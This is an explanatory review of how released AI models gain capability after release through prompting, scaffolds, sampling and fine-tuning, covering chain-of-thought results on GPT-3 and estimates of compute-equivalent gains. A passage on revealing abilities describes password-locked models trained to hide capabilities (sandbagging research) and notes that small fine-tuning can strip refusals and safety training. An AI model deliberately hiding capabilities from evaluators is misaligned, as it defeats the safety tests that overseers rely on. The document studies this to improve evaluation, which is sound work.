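# Capability jumps in AI models after their release: the documented cases

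## What counts as a capability jump after release

A capability jump after release occurs when a released AI model, or a model derived from its weights, performs substantially better than the released model did in its first published tests on the same or comparable tasks. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how a model responds to input. A company can publish a model with a set of scores, leave the weights unchanged, and learn months later that outsiders have far exceeded one of those scores by using a better prompt or extra software. This matters most for safety decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' published policies, counts nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stricter precautions apply. If a test underestimates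 a model's ability, the model can be judged to fall below a threshold that it actually meets.

### How a model gets its first scores

Developers first pre-train a large language model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The result, a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data or tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of teaching a model to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, one form of fine-tuning, the model generates its own answers and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can supply the reward.

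Other techniques change the prompt, the scaffold or the sampling settings without changing the weights. A prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model, and the same question can be written as many different prompts. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions, so that it can run a program, read the error message and try a correction. To produce each output token, the model scores every possible next token and a separate sampling procedure picks one, with a "temperature" setting that controls how random the choice is.

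In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify the model with the function its weights compute, and treat prompts, sampling and scaffolds as background conditions of the test. They compare this to testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The testers must first decide how good the light is, how long he may look, and whether he may pick the vase up.

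A developer testing a model before release must choose the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts per task, and the token budget (the maximum amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt), all with a launch date approaching. Good settings are not obvious in advance. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT models fine-tuned on public code. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) was 0.2 with one attempt per problem and 0.8 with a hundred.

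Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, and the elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and what it could score with better elicitation. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists, among the open problems of current evaluations, how poorly they account for scaffolds.

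The term post-deployment enhancement goes back at least to Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They used it for changes people make to a model after its initial deployment, and warned that these can cause capability jumps nobody had accounted for. The techniques they listed include fine-tuning, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, external tools, automated search for better prompts, and programs that build a model into larger software. They thought exhaustive testing was nearly impossible because a general model might be good at so many tasks, and they cited Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that some abilities are discovered only once a million people have access to the model.

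Post-training enhancement is a wider term for any technique that raises performance after initial training, whether before or after release. Researchers sometimes express the size of the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), larger models often benefit more from such techniques than smaller ones, so a technique that showed no benefit when tested on an older, smaller model may still improve its successor.

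### Three conditions

The definition breaks down into three conditions, and each causes some trouble at the edges.

The first condition is that the later result comes from the same weights or from weights derived from them. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a sufficiently complex scaffold amounts to a new model. That convention is reasonable for comparing models in a laboratory but poor for judging a release, because the people who build the scaffold start from what the developer published. Fine-tuned models count for the same reason, although their weights differ. A jump in a derived model can owe little to the original, though. Chen and colleagues trained Codex on 100 billion tokens and were surprised to find that starting from GPT's weights sped up training but gave no better final result than starting without them.

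There also has to be an earlier published test. GPT-3 solved 0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test built by Chen and colleagues, and Codex solved 28.8%. But both numbers came from the same paper, and the test did not exist when GPT-3 came out, so no one had relied on the zero when deciding how to release GPT-3. A team that measures both the "before" and the "after" also chooses the baseline, and a weak baseline makes the improvement look larger.

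Finally, the later result must be higher on comparable tasks, ideally the same set of problems. If the set has changed, someone needs to run the old method on the new problems too. The amount of effort can differ, since extra effort is usually what is being studied, but it should be recorded.

### Results that only look like jumps

Companies often keep a product's name while replacing the weights behind it. Chen and colleagues mention that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, ran on a distinct production version of Codex. A higher score from Copilot would therefore have been weak evidence about the model in their paper.

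A faulty first test can also create a false jump, because fixing its scoring rule can raise the score of a model that has not improved. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in the opposite direction, in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two updates because the scoring rule failed on a superficial change in how the model formatted its code.

Test contamination means that a model's training data includes questions or answers from a test. Kevin might score perfectly on the vases only because he remembers seeing them all with their labels. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of the code-sharing site GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from one programming contest site alone. After a model's release, the risk of contamination depends on what is changed. A better prompt leaves the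 model's weights as they were, so it is fairly safe, though the original score may already have benefited from contamination. Fine-tuning data collected after the test's publication is a much likelier source, and a scaffold with web search can look the answers up.

Removing refusals is harder to distinguish from a gain in ability. Suppose a model declines 60 of 100 questions on a hazardous subject and gets 30 of the other 40 right, for a score of 30%. Someone then trains the refusals away, and the model attempts every question with the same accuracy and scores 75%. Only its willingness to answer has changed. A tester can verify this by comparing accuracy on attempted questions, provided the refused questions were no harder than the rest. This is little reassurance about the hazard itself, because refusals can be easy to remove. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*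 (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a number of studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training.

### How large is a jump?

The size of a jump depends on how it is measured. A score that rises from 10% to 40% gains 30 percentage points and quadruples. The odds, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, go from 1:9 to 2:3, a sixfold increase. A rise from 60% to 90% is also 30 points and a sixfold increase in odds, but the score grows by only half. A rise from 90% to 99% adds nine points and increases the score by a tenth, but it multiplies the odds by eleven.

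Percentage points show how many more tasks in a hundred the model now completes, which is usually what a user wants to know. Multiples make gains from low baselines look large, and they are undefined when the baseline is zero, as it was when Codex was compared with GPT-3 on HumanEval. Odds treat the two ends of the scale alike, which makes them useful for comparing jumps that began at different scores. A claim of "four times better" is hard to interpret without the baseline. If the baseline was 1% on a test of a hundred tasks, the model completed only three more tasks, which might be due to luck.

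The number of attempts matters at least as much. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Its pass@5 score is therefore about 67%, more than triple its single-attempt score, even though the model is the same.

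This formula holds for a single task but goes badly wrong when applied to an average across tasks. Chen and colleagues print three example problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average is about 36%, from which the formula would predict 89% over five attempts. Calculating each problem separately gives 54%, because success on the easiest problem can't rise much further and success on the hardest remains very unlikely. Their own estimator avoids this mistake. For each problem, they drew n attempts (200 in their case), counted the c successes, and calculated 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), then averaged the results over the problems. C counts the ways of choosing k attempts, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the method assumes independent attempts, so it does not fit an agent that reads its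 own failed attempt before trying again.

On this measure, Codex scored 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher score is useful in practice only if there is a way to recognise the right answer. Codex-S, a further fine-tuned version, scored 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used the test's own checks to choose from a hundred. It scored 44.5% when they instead chose the answer to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token.

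### Revealing an ability or adding one

A technique that raises a model's score may bring out an ability already present in the weights or add a new one to them. Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability when it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some "reasonable" prompt gets it to do so. A reasonable prompt does not itself supply the ability, so it can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot include a French–English dictionary. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct steering of the model can bring out, from absent ones, which need training.

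Fine-tuning is hard to classify because it is training, yet sometimes a small amount produces a large gain. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide a known ability, performing well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitating a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned these models without the password. On tasks with long written answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A little training can therefore reveal an existing ability, but a large gain from it doesn't prove that the ability was there before, and the researchers concede that with ordinary models it is often impossible to tell.

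Reinforcement learning is the most thoroughly debated case of whether training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9% at 128 attempts. The researchers interpret this to mean that the training made existing solutions more frequent and added no new ones. Lucky guessing explains little of the result: among the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model answered, hand inspection found at least one sound line of reasoning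 for 24. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a small result in the same direction. After reinforcement learning, a model solved 29 grade-school problems that it had failed before, but the earlier version could solve all of them within 64 attempts. The paper allows that longer training can add modest reasoning gains.

Pre-training data covers these tasks heavily, and the choice of tasks may determine the answer. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's level, provided that pre-training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Using a large k also has a weakness. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with astronomically many attempts even random tokens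 would produce the right answer, which would not demonstrate mathematical ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore uses two thresholds, one for success so improbable that it counts as impossible and one for reliable success. A task that a model solves once in a thousand attempts falls between them.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent attempt to break down such a gain, found that part of it could be reproduced without the trained model. The study tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's single-attempt score from 10.00% to 19.32%. Forcing the untrained model to begin every answer with the word "Alright", as the trained one usually did, raised its score to 13.23%, about 35% of the gain, and anyone could have supplied that word.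 Using the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at roughly 4% of positions, raised the score to 18.44%, but those tokens had to come from the trained model.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method from *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), which had matched reinforcement learning's single-attempt scores by sampling differently from a model without that training. The method raised scores by two to four points on an easier mathematics set but gave no consistent gain on the competition problems. Their main result rests on one small model and one kind of task, and they describe the question as still under debate.

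A risk assessor mostly needs to know what people with a given kind of access can get out of a released model, and how much money, skill and time that takes. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their definition of possessing a capability suits users who can only prompt a model, but misses abilities that anyone with the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning. The techniques a tester ought to try therefore depend on users' access, whatever those techniques do inside the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety documents, gave one developer 25% for how it factors post-training enhancements into capability assessments. Evaluators also allow for later gains in their safety margin, the distance they keep between a measured capability and the level they judge dangerous.

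The distinction still matters somewhat when the added material supplies nearly all of the ability, as the code seems to have done for Codex. Someone with that much data and computing power could have started from a different model, so withholding this one would have changed little.

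## 2020–2022: step-by-step prompts raise GPT-3's reasoning scores

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, or individual weights, in May 2020. Its arithmetic was uneven. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, reported ten tests of simple arithmetic in plain language. GPT-3 did better when the prompt contained a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) than when it contained none (zero-shot prompting), and the paper described it as reasonably proficient. A small case study in *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) found that GPT-3 could add and subtract perfectly within 1,000 but could fail on larger numbers. It correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999, but gave the same answer when the researchers removed the last digit of the second number. The correct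 answer was 21111110. The first sum, or something close to it, was probably in GPT-3's training text.

Models did worse on word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and found that even the largest models did badly on it. They tried to improve the results with more training. A fine-tuned GPT-3 solved about a third of the problems, and 55% when a verifier, a second trained model, picked the best of many candidate solutions. On competition mathematics, models stayed under 10% even after fine-tuning, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023).

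Making the models bigger seemed to help little when prompts asked for the answer at once. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used such prompts to test the four sizes of the original GPT-3 on MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step word problems. Without examples, the smallest model, with about 0.3 billion parameters, got 2.0% right, and the largest got 3.3%.

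### Users notice first

In July 2020, about two months after the GPT-3 paper, some early OpenAI customers and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose premium version ran on GPT-3, found a way to improve the model's multiplication. GPT-3 got most multiplications wrong when they asked for the answer directly, but they could lead it to the right answer by writing a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the calculation one step at a time.

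*you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records an early example. One participant in the discussion wrote that the right prompts had been hard to find, that they had nearly given up more than once, and that people should care less about spectacle and more about reproducibility. The complaint was fair, because the users had no fixed set of problems and didn't count failed tries. Their reports show that GPT-3 sometimes succeeded, but not how often.

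Reynolds and McDonell then published a prompt of this kind in 2021, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", also without measuring it across a range of tasks. A year or more later, Kojima and colleagues tested it on MultiArith with a later version of GPT-3. The model scored 72.2% with the prompt and 17.7% with the plain question.

### Scratchpads

Researchers at Google made the first careful measurements, though on a different model. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad", a stretch of text before the final answer. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 leaves 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8. They tested this on long addition, evaluating polynomials, and predicting the output of Python programs.

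Most of the work involved fine-tuning. The prompt-only results came from a research model with 137 billion parameters. With four solved examples in the prompt, it evaluated 8.8% of 2,000 polynomials correctly when it had to answer directly and 20.1% with a scratchpad. On 200 small artificial programs, the score rose from 11% to 26.5%, but the researchers had relaxed the scoring rule for the scratchpad because the model kept giving the final value the wrong variable name. Under the original rule, the scratchpad score would have been roughly zero.

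Scratchpads could also lower scores. After fine-tuning on 374 real programming tasks, the scratchpad model predicted the outputs for only 5.1% of test tasks, compared with 10.3% for a model trained to answer directly. It reached 26.6% only after training on far more data: about 9 million single-line examples, about 670,000 step-by-step records of programs people had submitted to coding problems, and about 17,000 programs the model had generated.

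### Worked examples in the prompt

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presented a method that needs no additional training. Chain-of-thought prompting puts worked solutions in the few-shot examples, and the model imitates them.

Chain-of-thought prompting adds the working to the example problems in a prompt. In one test, the question is how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 for lunch and buying 6 more. The standard prompt first shows another problem, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and gives only the answer, 11. The model then answers the apple question with 27, which is wrong. The chain-of-thought prompt includes the working for Roger's problem: 2 cans of 3 are 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gives the correct answer,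 9.

The tests used eight such examples for most of the arithmetic and covered twelve problem sets: five of arithmetic, five of common sense and two of symbol manipulation. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. A later Codex model, code-davinci-002, rose from 19.7% to 63.1%, higher than the score of the fine-tuned GPT-3 with its verifier.

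The gains were mostly on problems that need several steps. Text-davinci-002 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on one-step arithmetic and from 79.5% to 73.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. On two common-sense sets from BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of test tasks, code-davinci-002 improved from 49.0% to 64.8% at working out dates and from 71.7% to 98.5% at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

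The prompt probably didn't teach the model much about how to do arithmetic, since solutions by other writers and examples taken from GSM8K itself also clearly beat the standard prompt. This is less certain for the symbol tasks. One asked the model to join the last letters of the words in a name, and the examples laid out the entire procedure. Wei and colleagues call these toy tasks, in which the model only has to repeat given steps on new symbols.

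"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022) describes an effort to write a prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of the paper's writers tried hard and failed, but a third wrote a chain of thought that solved the task perfectly. This should worry anyone who tests models, because without the third attempt the team might have concluded that the model lacked the ability. The paper interprets its results to mean that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

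### One added sentence

Kojima and colleagues used prompts without examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. They tested this on twelve sets of problems, mainly with text-davinci-002. On MultiArith, the model scored 78.7% with the added sentence and 17.7% without it. On GSM8K, it scored 40.7% with the sentence and 10.4% without.

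Five other prompts that encouraged reasoning, including the single word "First", scored above 70% on MultiArith, so a lucky choice of phrase can explain only a few points of the gain. Wording still mattered, as "Let's think" alone scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as no addition, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%.

Some of the paper's other gains are much less solid because the baseline was weak. The score on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, appears to jump from 12.7% to 54.8%. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so 12.7% suggests that the model was failing to give a usable answer. When the researchers changed the end of the plain prompt from "The answer (Yes or No) is" to "The answer is", the baseline rose to 54.3% and the gain vanished. The same change cut the gain on a coin-flip task from 79 points to 34. The arithmetic gains remained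 large after the change, with scores rising from 22.7% to 79.3% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 40.5% on GSM8K.

Splitting up a problem did not always help GPT-3. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a method that breaks numbers into their digits before adding them. A fine-tuned version of GPT-2, the much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, became very accurate with this method. When GPT-3 was shown the method through examples in the prompt, it did worse than in OpenAI's original tests.

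### Letting the answers vote

A chain of reasoning can go wrong at any step, and a model that always picks its likeliest next token has one chance to get through. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains for each problem and took the most common final answer. If the answers are a₁ to a₄₀, the method chooses the value a that maximises

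Σ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) counts one if the i-th chain ended in a and zero otherwise.

One example problem asks how far apart Henry's two stops are on a 60-mile ride if the first comes after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The likeliest single chain subtracted 20 from 60, left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains took different routes to the correct answer, 25. The method relies on sound reasoning converging on one answer while mistakes lead to different ones.

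Unlike the pass@k scores discussed earlier, majority voting doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Ordinary users could do it themselves with 40 times the computation, and Wang and colleagues report that five or ten chains give most of the benefit. The answers have to be comparable, so the method suits numbers or multiple-choice letters better than essays. It also doesn't help when a model's most common answer is wrong. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, scored 8.2% at joining the last letters of four words, both with and without voting.

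The experiments covered twelve sets of problems. The table gives the percentage scores on GSM8K from both papers. The two middle columns are for the same technique with the same eight examples, so the differences between them give some idea of how much scores vary between teams' runs.

| Model | Answer only (Wei and colleagues) | Worked steps (Wei and colleagues) | Worked steps (Wang and colleagues) | Vote of 40 (Wang and colleagues) | Outside access at the time |
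|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.6 | 46.9 | – | – | Through OpenAI's API |
| code-davinci-002 | 19.7 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 78.0 | Through OpenAI's API |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 74.4 | None |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | 17.1 | 27.7 | None |
| UL2, 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 7.3 | Downloadable weights |

### Why written steps help, and why small models gained nothing

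All these models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A model that must answer immediately therefore can't do more computation on a harder problem. Nye and colleagues argued that written steps help with this, because every extra token adds another pass through the layers. The steps also keep intermediate results in the text, where the model can read them, so it doesn't have to hold everything in its internal activations.

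Wei and colleagues tested which features of chain-of-thought prompting raise scores, using LaMDA on GSM8K. The model scored 6.5% with the standard prompt and 14.3% with the full chain of thought. It scored 5.4% when it wrote only an equation before its answer, and 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots, which adds tokens without adding content. When it wrote the reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%, which counts against the idea that the worked examples merely remind the model of relevant knowledge. So extra computation was not enough by itself, and the steps needed content and had to come before the answer. The dots were a limited test, because the row was only as long as the equation for the problem and the model had not been trained to use dots.

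The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad, where the model writes out its working, doesn't check whether one step follows from the last, and that longer calculations need longer scratchpads, which the model may not use reliably.

Chain-of-thought prompting mostly lowered the scores of small models. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, and the 350-million version from 2.2% to 0.5%. In the PaLM family, the 8-billion model fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, but the 62-billion model rose from 9.6% to 29.9% and the largest from 17.9% to 56.9%.

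The small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. They were weaker at basic arithmetic, failed to apply a pattern to new symbols, and often produced text without reaching an answer. Even the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24. The largest PaLM converted the feet to 48 inches, divided by 6, and got 8.

A calculation may explain why the benefit appears so abruptly. Suppose a problem takes four steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time, independently, solves 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of such problems. At 95% per step, it solves about 81%. A moderate improvement on each step therefore produces a large gain on the whole problem. Below a certain reliability, writing out the steps only gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

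Testers would naturally try a new prompt on a small, cheap model before deciding whether to try it on the large one. In this case, the small model's results wrongly suggested that the prompt was not worth trying. Wei and colleagues write that extrapolating from small models would not have predicted the result.

*TinyGSM* (2023), however, showed that a small model could also learn to solve many of these problems. It raised the GSM8K score of a later model with only 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2% by fine-tuning it on synthetic word problems and Python solutions, both written by GPT-3.5-turbo, a larger OpenAI model. Much of that gain came from the new training data, so it is weak evidence that a prompt could have elicited the same ability from a small model in 2020.

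### Which of these were jumps after release?

PaLM, often cited as the main example of chain-of-thought prompting, is not a post-release case. Wang and colleagues state that neither PaLM nor LaMDA was publicly available when they tested them. Google's researchers were finding better prompts for Google's own unreleased models, as a developer should hope to do before launch.

The OpenAI models were already in customers' hands. Even so, "GPT-3" covers several sets of weights. Wei and colleagues use the label for text-davinci-002, and Wang and colleagues use it for two Codex models. Only Kojima and colleagues include the original, which OpenAI's API calls davinci. They ran it in April and May 2022, with both the old and new kinds of prompt. Their MultiArith scores, in per cent:

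| Model | No examples: plain question | No examples: "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples: answers only | Eight examples: worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (original GPT-3) | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 (tuned) | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned later) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |

The top row is the clearest evidence of a jump. GPT-3 scored 8.1% on 600 MultiArith problems with the method OpenAI used in 2020, a few-shot prompt with bare answers. With worked steps, the same model scored 44.3% on the same problems. Chance error on a set of that size is about two percentage points. However, the baseline dates from 2022. OpenAI's first tests used plain sums, so nobody had published a MultiArith score for GPT-3 at its release. The later work did overturn the general impression that models of this kind could not handle multi-step problems.

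The best-known scores, 78.7% and 93.0%, come from text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had trained further. Comparing 93.0% with the original model's 3.3% would attribute the effects of two years of tuning to the prompt. When the prompt included eight examples with answers but no worked steps, tuning alone raised the score from 8.1% to 33.7%. Tuning also made worked steps far more effective, adding 59 points to text-davinci-002's score compared with 36 to the original's.

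It is unclear why tuning had this effect, because OpenAI had not published the training data. Kojima and colleagues thought memorisation was an unlikely explanation, since the gains appeared in several models and on tasks other than arithmetic. The dates support this for GSM8K, which came out in October 2021, while text-davinci-002's fine-tuning data ended that June by their account. MultiArith dates from 2015, so the later models may well have been trained on it.

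### From prompt to training

Nye and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 using reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers, with a smaller reward for longer scratchpads, so that it would learn to use them without being shown how. Developers later trained what are now called reasoning models with rewards for correct answers. These models write out long working before they reply, whether or not the user asks for it. Ordinary instruction tuning also often builds step-by-step reasoning into a model, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), an applied engineering paper that offers no measurement of the effect.

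The gain from asking for steps should therefore be much smaller now, because the plain prompt already produces them. The small model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the opening word "Alright", described earlier, was partway through this change, because training had taught it an opening that a user could otherwise have supplied.

In 2022, the gain from step-by-step reasoning appeared as a jump in the scores of models that customers already had. A reasoning model's first published score already includes that gain, so a tester who wanted to measure it separately would have to stop the model from writing out its steps.

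## 2023–2024: first measurements of what post-training work adds

By 2023, researchers had found many techniques, including step-by-step prompting, for getting more out of a model after its initial training. Each paper reported its gain in points on tests the researchers had chosen, and there is no obvious way to compare thirty points on grade-school arithmetic with ten on a general-knowledge quiz. The researchers also did not estimate how much better a model tested today might do in a year or two, which safety evaluators would like to know. Two groups tried to measure this within about three months of each other, and their results left quite different impressions. One concluded that most techniques are worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. The other put considerable work into improving agents built on GPT-4 and got a gain that could have been due to chance.

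### Compute-equivalent gain

Tom Davidson and three colleagues published *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* in December 2023. They took all their results from other researchers' papers and converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

The calculation starts with a model that took an amount of compute C to train. It scores p on some test, and p* on the same test once someone adds the enhancement. The next step is to estimate C′, the compute it would take to train a model that scores p* without the enhancement. Then

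CEG = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means the enhanced model does as well on that test as a plain model trained with five times the compute. The definition assumes that both models belong to the same family and that developers balanced model size against training data most efficiently.

C′ is hard to find because nobody trains a model to score exactly p*. Davidson and colleagues therefore looked for published cases in which a small model with the enhancement outscored a larger one without it. C′ should then exceed the larger model's training compute, so dividing that compute by the smaller model's gives a lower bound on the gain.

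In the GSM8K example from the previous section, a GPT-3 model with about 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier built by Cobbe and colleagues picked one. This beat a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on the same 7,500 training problems but used without a verifier. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. OpenAI trained both models on 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of their training compute is roughly the ratio of their sizes. Davidson and colleagues put that ratio at 26, which matches the 6.7 billion parameters they give elsewhere for a GPT-3 of the smaller size. The gain from the verifier is therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 26.

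Training the verifier took 7,500 problems with 100 solutions each, at about 200 tokens a solution. That makes 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion. But using it takes about 200 times the computation of a single answer, because the model writes 100 solutions and the verifier then reads them all.

Sometimes no small model had overtaken a large one, so Davidson and colleagues fitted a line to estimate how much compute an improvement was equivalent to. A later verifier, which learns from human judgements of every step in a solution, scored 8 points higher than one that learns only from final answers. A larger model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher than the smaller one. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using about 8 times the compute (200^(8/20)).

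This calculation depends heavily on how much the extra compute helps. If the 200-fold increase had added only 4 points, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as a gain of 200^(8/4), or 40,000. The verifier would be no better, but the figure would be higher because training a bigger model would help less. Davidson and colleagues warn about this problem and ran into it themselves. For Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text, one of their fitted lines gave a gain of 1.2 million on competition mathematics, and they thought some of these results were implausibly high.

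### Five kinds of technique

The survey sorted enhancements into tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and data. Some of its estimates, with their costs:

| Category | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of initial training | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer: calculator, search engine, calendar and others | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; about 1 on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
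| Prompting | A few solved examples | Over 26 on one collection of language tests; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Scaffolding | LATS: tree search over attempts | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
| Solution choice | Verifier picking from 100 solutions | Over 26 on GSM8K | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Minerva: carefully cleaned scientific text | Over 67 on the hardest mathematics; about 5 on easier tests | About 10% | 1 |
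| Data | InstructGPT: human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | About 0.3% | 1 |

A gain of 1 means no improvement. Being able to call a translation system did not make Toolformer better at translating. But Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on factual questions.

Apart from solved examples, the main prompting technique was chain-of-thought prompting. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it improved performance on grade-school mathematics as much as using about nine times more training compute would.

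LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is a scaffold in which a model writes several attempts at a program, tests them, reflects on the failures and continues from the most promising one. On HumanEval, the set of programming problems described earlier, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with only a basic prompt. The gain of 10 comes from outside estimates that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5.

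Solution choice means producing many answers and picking one. With AlphaCode, a competition programming system, a 300-million-parameter model given a million samples per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model given a thousand. Drawing a thousand times as many samples therefore improved results as much as using over 100 times more training compute.

The data category covers improvements to fine-tuning data. Ordinary web-text cleaning often removes the symbols in formulas, so Minerva's developers changed the procedure to keep them. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on the hardest mathematics tests. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 should be discounted heavily, because it was measured by how often human raters preferred the model's answers, and OpenAI had trained the model to please human raters.

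Davidson and colleagues estimated that, on relevant tests, a technique typically improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning a model to use a technique usually cost less than 1% of the initial training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, 0.01% of which is $5,000. Many organisations that could not pay for the training run could afford $5,000. That sum excludes labour, which can cost more. The step-by-step verifier used 800,000 human labels, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

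### How far to trust the estimates

Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in any single figure but think the figures are informative taken together. However, several of the likely errors push the figures upward, so they would not cancel out across the set. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique did well, and the survey normally kept the highest gain among the comparisons available for each test. On the other hand, many of the estimates are lower bounds, so a true gain could also be larger than the one in the table.

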